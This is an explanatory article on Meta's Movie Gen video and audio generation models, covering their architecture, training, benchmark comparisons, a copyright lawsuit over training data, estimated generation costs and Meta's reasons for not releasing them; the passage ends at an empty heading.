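# Meta Movie Gen: the video and audio generation models Meta announced in October 2024 and did not release

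## What Meta announced and how the video model works

On 4 October 2024, Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced Movie Gen, a suite of artificial intelligence models for making video and sound. Meta (2024) described four capabilities: generating a video from a written description (a prompt), generating a video of a particular person from a photo and a prompt, editing footage from a written instruction, and generating a soundtrack to fit a video. The suite has two base models, Movie Gen Video, with 30 billion parameters, and Movie Gen Audio, with 13 billion. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Meta trained the video model further to make the versions that insert a person or edit footage.

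The Movie Gen team described the models in a 92-page technical report, *Movie Gen* (2024). Meta also published a web page of sample clips, including a koala surfing and a ghost in a bedsheet dancing before a mirror, each with a summary of its prompt. It released the 1,003 prompts on which it had tested the video model, together with the model's unselected outputs for them. Meta did not release the models, so outsiders could neither download the parameters, as they can with Meta's Llama language models, nor try Movie Gen through a public service. In the announcement, Meta mentioned only a "potential future release".

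Meta presented Movie Gen as the third wave of its work on generated media, after the Make-A-Scene series and a second wave of image models, of which Emu (2023) is the best known. Its competitor OpenAI had previewed Sora, a model that turns text into realistic video, in February 2024 but had not released Sora to the public by October.

### From a prompt to a clip

Most users type prompts of fewer than ten words, while the captions in the training data average about 100. One of the sample prompts in the technical report, "A porcupine wearing a tutu, performing a ballet dance on a stage", has twelve. A model does best on inputs that resemble its training data, so a Llama 3 language model first expands the prompt into a longer description with a fixed structure and plain vocabulary. Meta's researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 write such expansions, had people pick out the good ones,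 and trained the 8-billion-parameter version on those because it is faster. But prompts that described motion too elaborately produced visible errors in the video.

Three text encoders, networks that turn text into lists of numbers, then process the expanded prompt. UL2, trained only on text, captures the meaning of the sentences. Long-prompt MetaCLIP comes from a model trained to match captions with pictures, so its numbers represent how things look. ByT5 works character by character, and Movie Gen uses it only for words that should appear in the picture, such as the lettering on a sign. The porcupine prompt doesn't call for any. The system also puts a tag such as "FPS-16" in front of the prompt to set the frame rate, which in turn determines the length of the clip.

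The main model never handles pixels. A clip of 256 frames at 768 × 768 pixels has about 151 million of them, so Movie Gen works in a latent, a compressed numerical version of the video. A separate network, the temporal autoencoder, learned from real images and videos how to make such latents and how to turn them back into pictures. It shrinks height, width and time by a factor of 8 each, which leaves 32 latent frames of 96 × 96 positions, with 16 numbers at every position. Movie Gen then cuts each latent frame into patches of 2 × 2 positions. One patch is one token, the unit that the main model processes, and the clip comes to

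32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens.

A 1024 × 576 landscape clip has the same number of pixels as a 768 × 768 square clip, and therefore the same number of tokens.

The main model is a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, in which every token can use information from every other token. With 73,728 tokens, there are about 5.4 billion pairs in each of the model's 48 layers. The number of pairs grows with the square of the token count, and much of Movie Gen's engineering is meant to handle that growth.

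Meta's researchers reused the building blocks of Llama 3 almost unchanged. They added a layer that lets the video tokens draw on the encoded prompt, and an input that indicates how much noise remains in the latent. A language model produces one word at a time, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. The researchers removed this restriction because Movie Gen produces all the frames together, which allows the first frame to depend on the last. In a trial with a smaller, 5-billion-parameter version, raters preferred the quality of this design to that of the diffusion transformer, the usual choice for video generators at the time. Its net win rate, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, was 18.63.

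The transformer's job is to turn random noise into a latent that decodes into a plausible video, and it learns this by a method called flow matching. Take the latent of a real training clip, x₁, and a latent of the same shape filled with random noise, x₀. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real clip. (The exact formula leaves a trace of noise, one part in 100,000, at the end.) As t grows, the mixture travels in a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity along that line is simply x₁ − x₀. The model, u, receives the mixture, the encoded prompt p and the value of t, and has to predict the velocity. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average squared error:

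loss = average of ‖u(xₜ, p, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

When the system generates a new clip, it has no x₁ to aim at. It starts from pure noise, uses the model to predict the velocity, moves the latent a small step in that direction, and repeats. The early steps determine the scene and its motion, so Meta's researchers made them smaller than the later ones. Of the 50 steps, the first 25 are identical to the first 25 of a 250-step run, and the other 25 get progressively longer to cover the remaining distance. Most video generators at the time used diffusion, an older method that also starts from noise. On the small version of the model, flow matching beat diffusion by 16.53 on quality and by 7.08 on fidelity to the prompt.

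The autoencoder's decoder turns the finished latent into 256 frames, which last 16 seconds at 16 frames per second or 10.67 seconds at 24. Compression loses some detail, and the autoencoder smooths away fine texture where there is fast motion.

A separate 7-billion-parameter model, the spatial upsampler, then raises the clip's resolution from 768 pixels to full HD (1080p). It starts with a plain enlargement and generates the missing fine detail. Memory limits restricted its training to 14-frame clips, so it processes longer videos in overlapping windows and averages the overlaps at every step to hide the seams.

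### Training

Meta trained the model on the order of 100 million videos and a billion images, all captioned, using up to 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips at once. An image counts as a one-frame video, so one model can train on both. The first stage used only images, at 256 pixels. The second added videos at the same resolution, and the third used both images and videos at 768 pixels. A full-length clip has 8,192 tokens at 256 pixels, a ninth as many as at 768, so training at the lower resolution takes less computation. The 768-pixel stage used most of the computing, even though the model trained on only about 74 million video samples in that stage, compared with 395 million in the second.

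Meta's researchers filtered the training videos heavily. They started with a pool of videos between four seconds and two minutes long and cut single-shot clips of 4 to 16 seconds from them. For the strictest set, requiring at least 768 pixels in both directions left a quarter of the pool, requiring a landscape format left 7 percent, and removing videos with on-screen text left less than 2 percent. Further filters removed ugly, static, jerky and near-duplicate clips and reduced the number of clips of overly common subjects, leaving 0.94 percent. Some of these filters address faults the researchers had seen in the model's output, such as black borders it had learned from training videos.

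A version of Llama 3 that handles video wrote the captions for the training videos, and a classifier added labels for 16 kinds of camera movement, so users can ask for a tracking shot. In the researchers' tests, using these captions instead of ones stitched together from three still frames improved the match between prompt and clip by 10.8 points and left visual quality about the same.

Meta's researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. People selected videos with good lighting, vivid colours, real movement and a steady camera, trimmed each one to its best stretch, and corrected the machine-written captions by hand. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of the model on different selections and averaged their parameters. Raters preferred fine-tuned models to the pre-trained one by 34.65 on overall quality, a large gain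 for a stage that needed 512 chips.

### Where the data came from

Meta disclosed very little about where the training data came from. The announcement mentions "a combination of licensed and publicly available datasets", and the technical report describes the data as "internet scale". Meta did not name the video datasets or the licensors, and it did not say whether the "publicly available" videos included public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The published filters deal with picture, motion and repetition, but not with who owns a clip.

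In July 2025 two producers of adult films, Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, sued Meta in California. Their complaint, quoted in TorrentFreak's *Copyright Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Pirating Adult Films for AI Training*, alleges that Meta downloaded at least 2,396 of their films over the file-sharing system BitTorrent "for purposes of acquiring content to train its Meta Movie Gen" and other models. In a passage that Futurism reproduced, the plaintiffs argue that Meta would want the films because they contain long scenes without cuts, from which a model can learn continuity. That argument fits Movie Gen poorly, because its pipeline starts from videos of at most two minutes and trains on clips of at most 16 seconds, although somebody could have cut up longer films beforehand.

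Meta denies the allegation and asked the court to dismiss the case in October 2025. According to TorrentFreak's *Tit-For-Tat*, Meta argued that roughly 22 downloads a year across dozens of its internet addresses suggested "private personal use" by employees or visitors, and that many of the downloads came before the AI training in question. That annual figure covers only the 157 downloads that the plaintiffs traced to Meta's own addresses. They count 6,008 in all, most of them through outside servers that they say Meta controlled.

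Judge Eumi Lee let the case go ahead on 11 June 2026. She thought the download patterns were regular enough to suggest that an algorithm was downloading the films for a business purpose. Courthouse News' *Meta can't dodge porn producer's copyright claims over AI training* reports that she also held that the plaintiffs need not show that their films were used to train any specific model, because the infringement they allege is the torrenting itself. The suit could therefore end, even in the plaintiffs' favour, without establishing what Meta trained Movie Gen on. A Meta spokesperson called the claims "bogus" and said the company takes deliberate steps to avoid training on such material.

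In an amended complaint of 7 July 2026, the plaintiffs expanded their claim to 2,973 films (McGrady, 2026, *Meta Platforms Shifts Blame to 'Data Engineer' in VMG Lawsuit*). At the statutory maximum of $150,000 a film, damages would be about $446 million. The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true, and the two sides are now exchanging evidence. In a status report of 21 October 2026, Meta acknowledged that several employees appear to have viewed or opened the plaintiffs' films (Van der Sar, *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows*). It maintained that it had found no sign of torrenting with its knowledge or for its benefit, and that none of the activity it had identified related to AI training. Judge Lee has since formally designated a separate case against a former Meta employee as related to this one, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the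 World, a website that follows AI copyright suits.

### How the video model compared with its rivals in 2024

To test Movie Gen Video, Meta's researchers showed raters two clips side by side, made from the same prompt, one by Movie Gen and one by a rival model. The raters picked a winner or declared a tie. A majority of three votes decided each question about visual quality or the match to the prompt, and a majority of six decided the more subjective questions of realness and beauty. The comparisons with three of the four rivals used the 1,003 prompts that Meta later released, which cover people, animals, scenery, physics and deliberately odd subjects. The researchers used human raters because the usual automatic scores for video do not match human judgement. The table gives Movie Gen's net win rates, so a negative number means that the rival won more comparisons.

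| Rival | Overall quality | Consistency between frames | Amount of motion | Realness | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen3 | 35.02 | 33.1 | −1.72 | 48.49 | 10.45 |
| LumaLabs | 60.58 | 42.14 | 23.59 | 61.83 | 12.23 |
| OpenAI Sora | 8.23 | 8.22 | 8.86 | 11.62 | 17.72 |
| Kling 1.5 | 3.87 | 13.5 | −10.04 | 37.09 | −1.99 |

Raters' judgments varied when the researchers ran the same comparisons four times on 381 of the prompts. The net win rate for overall quality had a standard deviation of 5.07 points. Given that variation, Movie Gen's leads over Runway and LumaLabs are solid, its lead over Sora is suggestive, and its result against Kling, a Chinese model, is a tie. Kling clearly won on the amount of motion. The technical report gives the standard deviation of that measure as 1.68 in one place and 3.98 in another, but Movie Gen's loss of 10.04 points is more than twice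 either figure. The measure counts all movement, including distorted movement, and Kling did worse on consistency between frames, so Meta's researchers concluded that Kling sometimes produces large, unnatural motion.

The Sora result deserves the least weight. OpenAI had not given outsiders access, so Meta could use only the 158 clips that OpenAI had published, presumably its best. To compensate, the researchers generated five Movie Gen clips for each of those prompts and picked the best by hand. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts it made for each Sora clip, so this correction may be too small or too large. Movie Gen also used 500 equal steps for this comparison instead of its usual 50. The sample of 158 prompts is also small. If rater noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, as independent errors do, the standard deviation for this comparison would be nearer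 8 than 5, which is about the size of Movie Gen's lead.

Meta ran the evaluation itself, choosing the prompts, writing the raters' guidelines and auditing their answers. To make the comparison fairer, it reduced its clips to the rival's resolution and used unselected outputs from both sides wherever it could get them. It also released prompts and clips that let others compare new models with Movie Gen without Meta's help. The table uses the autumn 2024 versions of the rival models. Meta collected the Runway and LumaLabs clips on 23 September and the Kling clips two days later.

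## Personalized video, text-based editing and generated sound

The main obstacle to extending the video model to personalization and editing was a lack of suitable training data. Captioned clips are plentiful, but few come with a separate photo of the person in them, and almost none with an edited version of the footage.

### Personalization

To make a personalized video, the user supplies a photo of a face and a prompt, such as "A person wearing a fur-lined hat rides a llama". The system cuts out the face so that the photo's background cannot influence the clip. A vision encoder from MetaCLIP, a model the system also uses for prompts, encodes the face, and an extra layer converts the result to the same format as the encoded prompt. The video model receives the encoded face and prompt joined end to end. Movie Gen uses the same parameters for everyone and needs one photo of each person, whereas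 some earlier methods, such as DreamBooth, retrain a model for each new person, which becomes impractical with many users.

Meta drew the training data from the clips it had used for the video model. It selected those whose captions mentioned people, checked one frame per second, and kept the clips in which software found a single face that stayed the same throughout, leaving on the order of a million. Five frames from each clip served as reference photos, so the model received a face and had to generate the clip it came from.

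These pairs taught the model to copy the head pose, expression and gaze in the photo. Because the photo was a frame from the target clip, copying them reduced the training error, and the model had no way to distinguish the person's lasting features from a momentary pose or expression. People in the generated clips tended to stare at the camera with an unnatural expression.

To break the link, the researchers needed photos from outside the clip. They found on the order of 10,000 real ones, in scenes filmed from several camera angles, and made about a million more with an image generator. The generator took the first frame of a clip and redrew the person with other expressions, head poses and lighting. A face-recognition model compared each result with the original, and the researchers discarded any with a similarity score below 0.7. They used the outside photos only late in training, after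 the model had learned to preserve a person's likeness in short clips and then in full-length ones. A final round of training used about a thousand hand-picked clips.

The correction reduced the likeness somewhat. Raters judged whether the generated face was really, somewhat or not similar to the photo. With photos from the same clip only, they found the best frame at least somewhat similar in 90.10 percent of cases. With outside photos the share fell to 71.79 percent, and after the final round it was 65.52 percent. The outside photos did improve the naturalness of the motion, with a net win rate of 26.14, and the match to the prompt, with a net win rate of 27.36. The better match to the prompt makes sense, because a model that copies the photo's expression cannot follow a prompt that asks for a different one.

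The main test compared Movie Gen with only one other model, ID-Animator, an earlier research model that also works from a single photo. It used 330 combinations of photo and prompt, with 50 people who were not in Movie Gen's training data. In the best frame, Movie Gen's face was at least somewhat similar to the person in the photo in 65.52 percent of cases, against 3.69 percent for ID-Animator. In the worst frame, the figures were 60.19 and 3.08 percent. Movie Gen also beat ID-Animator on overall quality, by 64.74 points.

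The rival model almost never produced a recognisable face, so it was easy to beat, though Meta's researchers wrote that commercial systems lacked the capability at the time. Movie Gen's own score is more informative. In about a third of its clips, raters saw no resemblance to the photo even in the best frame, and the other two thirds include faces rated only "somewhat similar".

Personalization also narrowed what the model could depict. In a comparison before the final round, the personalized model lost to the ordinary video model by 11.25 points on matching the prompt and by 5.16 on the amount of motion, while overall quality was about equal. The researchers attribute this to the smaller range of activities and objects in clips of one person.

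### Editing

The editing model takes a video and an instruction. For a clip of a person releasing a lantern, Meta's examples include adding tinsel streamers to the lantern, turning it into a bubble and moving the scene to a city park. The model should change only what the instruction names. To do this, the system compresses the original clip into a latent and joins it, position by position, to the noisy latent that becomes the new clip, so each token contains a patch of the original and the matching patch of the output. The model also receives a label for the type of edit, such as adding an object or changing the background.

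No large collection of videos paired with edited versions existed, so the researchers trained the model in three stages, each closer to the real task than the last.

The researchers began with images, because collections of edited images do exist. Each example consists of a picture, an instruction and the result, and the model treated the pictures as one-frame videos. To preserve its ability to produce motion, the researchers also trained it on ordinary video generation, with a black video in place of the original, for one batch to every five of image edits. After 30,000 steps the model edited pictures precisely, but its edited videos were very blurry. The researchers attributed this to the model never having received an input of more than one frame.

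The next stage therefore used artificial examples with many frames. Llama 3 read a clip's caption, such as "A person walking down the street", and wrote an editing instruction, such as "Put the person at the beach". The model from the image stage applied the instruction to one frame. Software then repeatedly applied the same random transformations to the original and edited frames to make two matching sequences. These looked like a camera moving over a photograph, with no motion inside the picture. The researchers added a second task with real motion, in which the model had to paint a named object in a given colour throughout a real clip. Tracking software supplied the correct answer. A thousand training steps removed most of the blur, and raters preferred the result to that of the image stage in 89.29 percent of comparisons. But newly added objects moved too little, and their colours were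 sometimes too strong.

The last stage used backtranslation, a method borrowed from machine translation. For a real clip captioned "Apples on a table", for example, Llama 3 wrote the instruction "Put the apples in a small basket", and the model from the second stage made the edit, with its usual faults. Training on this pair directly would teach the model to reproduce those faults, so the researchers reversed it. Llama 3 wrote the opposite instruction, "Remove the small basket and put the apples on the table", and the model had to turn the faulty basket clip back into the real one, which has natural movement and colour.

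Raters preferred the model trained with backtranslation to one trained on the unreversed pairs in 70.23 percent of comparisons, although it followed instructions slightly less well (44.66 percent, where 50 is a tie). It won 60.82 percent of comparisons with the second-stage model, a smaller gain than the second stage had brought.

Meta tested the finished model on two benchmarks. TGVE+, which already existed, has 76 short, square, low-resolution clips with seven instructions each. Meta built the other from more varied footage and paid crowd workers to write the instructions. The table shows how often raters preferred Movie Gen, where 50 is again a tie.

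| Rival | Overall | Following the instruction | Preserving the original | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On TGVE+* | | | | |
| InsV2V | 70.85 | 73.75 | 66.60 | 70.73 |
| Emu Video Edit (EVE) | 74.38 | 69.48 | 70.05 | 75.18 |
| STDF | 74.43 | 84.43 | 61.60 | 73.21 |
| SDEdit | 80.59 | 85.51 | 90.07 | 76.19 |
| Fairy | 84.91 | 84.15 | 77.52 | 84.20 |
| Tune-A-Video | 89.70 | 85.00 | 81.94 | 91.57 |
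| *On Meta's benchmark* | | | | |
| Runway Gen3, style edits only | 59.72 | 55.55 | 73.61 | 58.33 |
| SDEdit | 91.96 | 94.37 | 86.34 | 85.14 |
| Runway Gen3, all edits | 93.33 | 88.14 | 98.33 | 83.14 |

Meta's researchers consider EVE the previous best, and their main result is that raters preferred Movie Gen to EVE in more than 74 percent of comparisons. (One passage in *Movie Gen* misstates this share as "74% more often".) Raters preferred Movie Gen to InsV2V slightly less often than to EVE.

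Runway was the only commercial product in the test, and it lost by a wide margin. Its video-to-video tool keeps the general structure of a clip but loses fine detail, so it does badly at removing one object and leaving everything else untouched. It is better suited to changing the style of a whole clip. On that task, Movie Gen's lead shrank to 59.72 and came mostly from preserving the original.

On an automatic metric that compares the edited clip with a caption of the desired result, EVE scored slightly higher than Movie Gen, and SDEdit scored higher than Movie Gen on Meta's own benchmark. However, unlike Movie Gen, both rivals receive that caption as an input. The researchers acknowledged that errors remained in both generated and edited videos, especially with complex geometry, the handling of objects, physics and things that change state.

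### Sound

Movie Gen Audio takes a video, with or without a written description, and produces a 48 kHz soundtrack that can include ambient sound, sound effects and instrumental music. For an effect such as the splash when somebody hits the water, the picture determines both the sound and its timing. Ambient sound may come from something out of view, so the model has to add sounds that probably belong to the setting, such as birdsong in a forest. Background music has no source in the scene and should follow the mood and the cuts. The researchers trained one model for all three because they depend on each other. Music, for example, should get quieter when an effect matters.

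Like the video model, the audio model uses flow matching on compressed data. An audio autoencoder reduces each second of sound to 25 steps of 128 numbers, so 30 seconds make 750 tokens, about a hundredth as many as a full video clip takes up. MetaCLIP encodes every video frame, and the system adds the result to the audio step closest in time. This aligned the sound with the picture better than appending the video information to the end of the audio sequence.

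The written description has a fixed format. It gives a quality score from 1 to 10, notes whether there is speech or singing, describes the sounds, and states how likely music is and in what style. Other models generated these descriptions for the training data. The quality score lets the model learn from poor recordings without imitating them, because the system can specify a high score when generating sound. It sets the score to 7.0 for sound effects alone and 8.0 when there is music. When the researchers set it to 5.0, the model produced natural sound with wind noise, or music with broken bass.

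Training used on the order of a million hours of sound and took 14 days on 384 chips. A classifier identified the types of sound in each clip, and another model estimated whether the sound belonged to the scene, since a model can't learn much about the sound of waves from a clip with a pop song dubbed over it. Most of the training data was sound from the scene, with a small share of background music. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on professionally produced clips and on high-quality audio without video, which improved overall quality by 41.7 points.

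#### Longer soundtracks

Meta's announcement says the model can generate up to 45 seconds of audio. The technical report says 30 seconds in a single pass, which is also the length of the longest audio the model trained on. Meta did not explain the difference. Longer audio requires an extension method. During training, the researchers often hid most of a soundtrack and had the model fill in the gap, so it can continue existing sound, add sound before it or repair a passage in the middle.

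For a long film, the system generates sound in overlapping segments. It blends the overlaps at every generation step, much as the spatial upsampler does, fading one segment out as the next fades in. Neighbouring segments therefore influence each other from the start. On overall quality, raters preferred this method by 34.5 points to generating segments separately and placing them end to end, with no clear difference in the timing of effects. The test clips had only two segments of up to 5.5 seconds each, because few long generated films were available and raters had trouble concentrating on them. The only evidence for coherent sound over several minutes is therefore a handful of samples. In one, for the short film *Airhead*, the music builds as a balloon floats around the world and fades in the last scene.

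#### Comparisons with other audio models

Meta compared sound effects on 527 clips that Movie Gen Video generated and on 51 real clips. The table gives Movie Gen Audio's net win rates.

| Rival | Overall quality, generated clips | Right sound, generated clips | Timing, generated clips | Overall quality, real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Foley | 91.0 | 81.8 | 70.9 | 76.6 |
| VTA-LDM | 71.7 | 76.5 | 72.8 | 32.9 |
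| Seeing&Hearing, with text | 71.5 | 59.4 | 51.4 | 76.8 |
| FoleyCrafter | 71.4 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 69.2 |
| Pika, with text | not tested | not tested | not tested | 41.9 |
| ElevenLabs | 31.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 13.2 |

The margins of error are at most 6 points for the generated clips but between 9 and 22 for the real ones, so the lead over ElevenLabs on real clips could be due to chance. ElevenLabs' model came closest to Movie Gen even though it worked from text alone, without seeing the video, which suggests that the competition was weak in 2024. Movie Gen generates eight candidates for every soundtrack and keeps the highest-ranked one, which gave it another advantage if its rivals made only one attempt each.

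The test of sound effects and music together used 107 segments from 26 short films. Seeing&Hearing, the only competitor that could generate both at once, lost to Movie Gen by 89.9 points. Combining its effects with music from a separate text-to-music service did far better, losing by 12.5 points on overall quality, barely more than the margin of error of 11.8. Movie Gen had a clearer lead of 32.5 points on how well the music suited the mood, as one would expect when the competing music generator does not take the film as input.

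Meta released the 527 clips with Movie Gen's soundtracks, and other groups have since tested their models on them. In *MMAudio* (2025), 23 participants compared Movie Gen with a model of 1.03 billion parameters trained on about 8,200 hours of sound. On a five-point scale, both scored 3.93 for audio quality. Movie Gen scored slightly higher for how well the sounds fit the videos (4.36 against 4.26) and slightly lower for timing (3.52 against 3.62). The participants heard soundtracks for only five videos, too few for such small differences to show which model is better. Even so, a tie is a weak result for a model with thirteen times the parameters and, going by the published training times, more than 400 times the chip-hours. In Meta's own trials, increasing the parameters from 9 to 13 billion improved timing but made no clear difference to quality.

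Movie Gen's extra training data probably helped it handle a wider range of scenes. MMAudio, whose training set included 516 swimming videos, scored higher than Movie Gen on an automatic measure of how well sound fits picture for a clip of splashing water. For a clip of someone scooping mashed potatoes, which its training videos did not cover, it scored about a third as high as Movie Gen. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Video-to-Audio Generation with Cross-Modal Alignment in Latent Space*, found a similar pattern with a 169-million-parameter model trained on about 400 hours of data. With detailed captions, it scored slightly higher than Movie Gen on audio quality (8.18 to 8.01) but much lower on fit (25.78 to 35.86).

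The measure of fit, a score from a model called ImageBind, deserves some caution because Seeing&Hearing uses ImageBind to steer its output. Without text, Seeing&Hearing scored slightly higher than Movie Gen in Meta's tests, but raters thought Movie Gen's sounds fitted much better.

The model in *HunyuanVideo-Foley* (2025) beat MMAudio on the same clips in quality, timing and fit. MMAudio had roughly matched Movie Gen, so Meta's audio model had probably lost its lead by August 2025.

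Meta's researchers admitted that the sound can fall out of sync with the video when movements are rapid and frequent, as in tap dancing, or when they are small or hidden, as footsteps often are. The model also cannot reliably identify which chords a guitarist is playing. Snap Research also found that Movie Gen's soundtracks lacked precise timing when it tested its own model on clips with distinct actions, but Snap is a competitor and chose the clips.

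#### No speech

Movie Gen Audio does not generate speech or singing. According to *Movie Gen*, generating speech for people in the scene is "challenging when transcripts are not provided", and faults in generated video make it harder. The researchers left out narration because text-to-speech systems can already produce it from a script. They described the lack of voices as a design choice, which is consistent with the training data. The first round of training included on the order of 100,000 hours of clips that combined voices with other sounds, but the fine-tuning clips had no vocals. Google had already published samples from a video-to-audio model that could produce speech as well as effects and music.

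Adding a voice afterwards can make the soundtrack worse. The model in *Foley-Omni* (2026) generates complete soundtracks, including speech, and listeners rated its sound quality and timing above those of systems that make the parts separately and then mix them.

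## Why Meta withheld the models: cost, safety and deepfakes

Meta did not offer Movie Gen as a product or publish the models' parameters for others to download. Several outlets repeated the explanation in October 2024 that Movie Gen was too slow and expensive, but this accounts only for the decision not to offer it as a product.

### Why there was no product

Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, wrote on Threads that Meta would not be ready to release a product "anytime soon" because "it's still expensive and generation time is too long" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Shows Off its ‘Industry-Leading’ AI Video Generator Called Movie Gen*, 2024). In its announcement, Meta also listed generation time among the things it could improve, and gave no safety reason for holding the models back.

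According to Axios' *Meta unveils advanced video-creation AI*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice president of generative AI, ruled out a consumer version in 2024 but said that Meta was "very much on the productization path". Connor Hayes, a vice president of product, said that Meta did not yet know what the product would look like, according to The Backlog's *Meta has 'no concrete product plan' for generative video*. Engadget's *Meta's Movie Gen looks like a huge leap forward for AI video* called the project "purely research at the moment", which accurately described its status but not Meta's plans.

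The output was also unreliable. The New York Times saw a demonstration in which the model, asked for a dog in a park talking on a cellphone, attached a human hand to the phone. The Oman Observer ran the Times article as *Meta unveils instant AI video generator with sounds*.

Safety was also a factor in the product decision, though Cox didn't mention it. Bloomberg reported that Meta was still working out how to stop people from making inappropriate or unflattering personalized videos of others without their consent. Al-Dahle told the Times that the company was still testing the technology to understand its risks and how to reduce them. Axios wrote, without attributing the point to Meta, that safety concerns and the need for processing power complicate any broad release of such tools.

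### What a clip cost to generate

Meta published no price per clip, so the figures below are rough estimates based on details in *Movie Gen*, not Meta's own numbers. They cover only the main model, for a full-length clip of 73,728 tokens.

In each pass through the model, every parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition:

2 × 30 billion × 73,728 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

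Attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another, comes on top of that. For every pair of tokens in each of the 48 layers, the model compares two lists of 6,144 numbers and uses the result to weight a third, which takes about four operations per number:

4 × 73,728² × 6,144 × 48 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

One pass therefore takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations. A clip needs 50 steps, and each step needs two passes for classifier-free guidance. The model predicts the velocity once with the prompt and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. The 100 passes take about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. An Nvidia H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated peak, would need about 45 minutes to make a clip of at most 16 seconds.

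The same calculation for other outputs, assuming 50 steps in every case, shows how quickly attention becomes most of the computation as the number of tokens grows.

| Output | Tokens | Operations per pass from parameters (trillions) | Operations per pass from attention (trillions) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, 768 pixels | 2,304 | 138 | 6 | 36 seconds |
| Full-length clip, 256 pixels | 8,192 | 492 | 79 | 2.4 minutes |
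| Full-length clip, 768 pixels | 73,728 | 4,424 | 6,412 | 45 minutes |
| Clip twice as long, 768 pixels | 147,456 | 8,847 | 25,649 | 2.4 hours |

Doubling the length of a clip would more than triple the computation required. Meta researcher Andrew Brown said in a 2025 Stanford talk, *Transformers for Video Generation*, that 73,000 tokens was about the longest sequence the team could feasibly train on. He suggested that longer clips would need stronger compression or a model that produces video in successive chunks.

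The 45 minutes is already a large reduction from the almost four hours a clip would take on one chip with 250 equal steps. Taking fewer equal steps would have changed the output, because even runs of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps produced visibly different scenes and motion. The researchers instead took small steps early and larger ones later, and reported that 50 such steps could reproduce even a 1,000-step result, a speed-up of about 20 times. Distillation, which trains a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps, could have cut the time further but would have required more training.

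Splitting the work on one clip among many chips would address Cox's complaint about waiting time, but it would not make the clip any cheaper. The eight H100s in one of Meta's servers would take just under six minutes if they divided the work perfectly. That is consistent with the Times article, which says the demonstration clips took minutes, although Meta did not disclose how many chips it used. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, each clip would cost a little over $2. Generating a million clips a day would keep about 31,000 H100s running continuously, five times as many as Meta used at once to train the model.

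Raising the resolution to full HD takes more computation, perhaps a lot more. The upsampler has only 7 billion parameters and can work in as few as 20 steps, but it compresses each frame separately, so it doesn't get the eightfold reduction that the main model gets from compressing time. The soundtrack takes little computation by comparison. A pass of the audio model over 30 seconds of sound takes around 2 × 10¹³ operations, less than a five-hundredth of the number in a pass of the video model.

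Cost was an obstacle in 2024, but it was likely to shrink. Zhang and colleagues' *TurboDiffusion* (2025), listed in Gwern's *‘video generation’ directory*, reports making video diffusion models 100 to 200 times faster. A similar speedup for Movie Gen, if possible, would cut the 45 minutes to less than half a minute.

### Why there were no open weights

The cost of running Movie Gen cannot explain why Meta kept the parameters private, because whoever downloads a model pays to run it. Meta had already released a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, more than 13 times as many as Movie Gen Video has.

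According to Reuters' *Meta, challenging OpenAI, announces new AI model that can generate video*, Meta's spokespeople said that outside developers would probably not get Movie Gen to use freely, as they had Llama, and that Meta considers the risks of each model individually. They declined to comment on its assessment of Movie Gen. Meta therefore implied that the risks were too high for an open release, without naming them or explaining how it had weighed them. This was cautious for Meta, which, as the Times pointed out, had usually shared its AI more freely than OpenAI and argued that the dangers were smaller than they seemed.

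Risk may not have been the only reason. The spokespeople also said Meta would put Movie Gen into its own products the following year, and a company has less reason to give away a model it hopes to compete with. Releasing the parameters might also have led to copyright claims over the training data. Brown told his Stanford audience that the videos were "completely licensed", but the announcement also mentions publicly available data. Meta has not publicly given competition or copyright as a reason.

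*Movie Gen* ends with a paragraph on safety, which describes the models as research that needs "multiple improvements" before deployment. It says the models may learn unintended associations, or biases from the training videos and the language of the prompts, and that the study covered only English prompts. Meta says that "when we do deploy these models", it will add safety models to reject prompts and outputs that violate its policies. The paragraph does not mention deepfakes, consent or watermarks.

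In *This AI System Can Deepfake Video from a Single Photo* (2024), a post on the legal technology blog eDiscovery Today, Doug Austin complained after a brief scan of Meta's 92-page paper that it did not seem to address any planned guardrails. This was not quite right, since Meta did promise filters, but it gave no details of how they would work or how well.

Such filters depend on Meta running the model. Someone running it on their own computer can leave the filters out, which is the strongest safety argument against releasing Movie Gen's parameters the way Meta released Llama's. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee et al., 2025) argues that companies' choices predictably shape patterns of misuse.

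Filters are also a weak defence against the misuse that Bloomberg described. A harmless prompt, such as one for a person dancing at a party, can produce an abusive video if the user uploads someone else's photo without permission, and neither the prompt nor the finished clip shows whether that person agreed. A product would need some way to check that the face belongs to the user or to someone who has given permission.

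### The fear of deepfakes

Meta announced Movie Gen a month before the US presidential election of 5 November 2024. Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, had warned in Time magazine that a deepfake video could be the campaign's "October surprise". GZERO Media reported his warning and noted that faked images and audio of Donald Trump and Joe Biden had already circulated, but that deepfake videos were not yet common. Reuters connected the launch with lawmakers' worries about deepfakes in elections in the United States, Pakistan, India and Indonesia. The Times cited unnamed experts who feared that tools like Movie Gen would make online disinformation quick and cheap.

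Movie Gen posed almost no threat to that election, because Meta had given access only to a small group of professionals and Al-Dahle had ruled out a consumer product before the end of the year. The concern made more sense as a warning about what people would do with such models once one was publicly available.

#### Videos from a single photo

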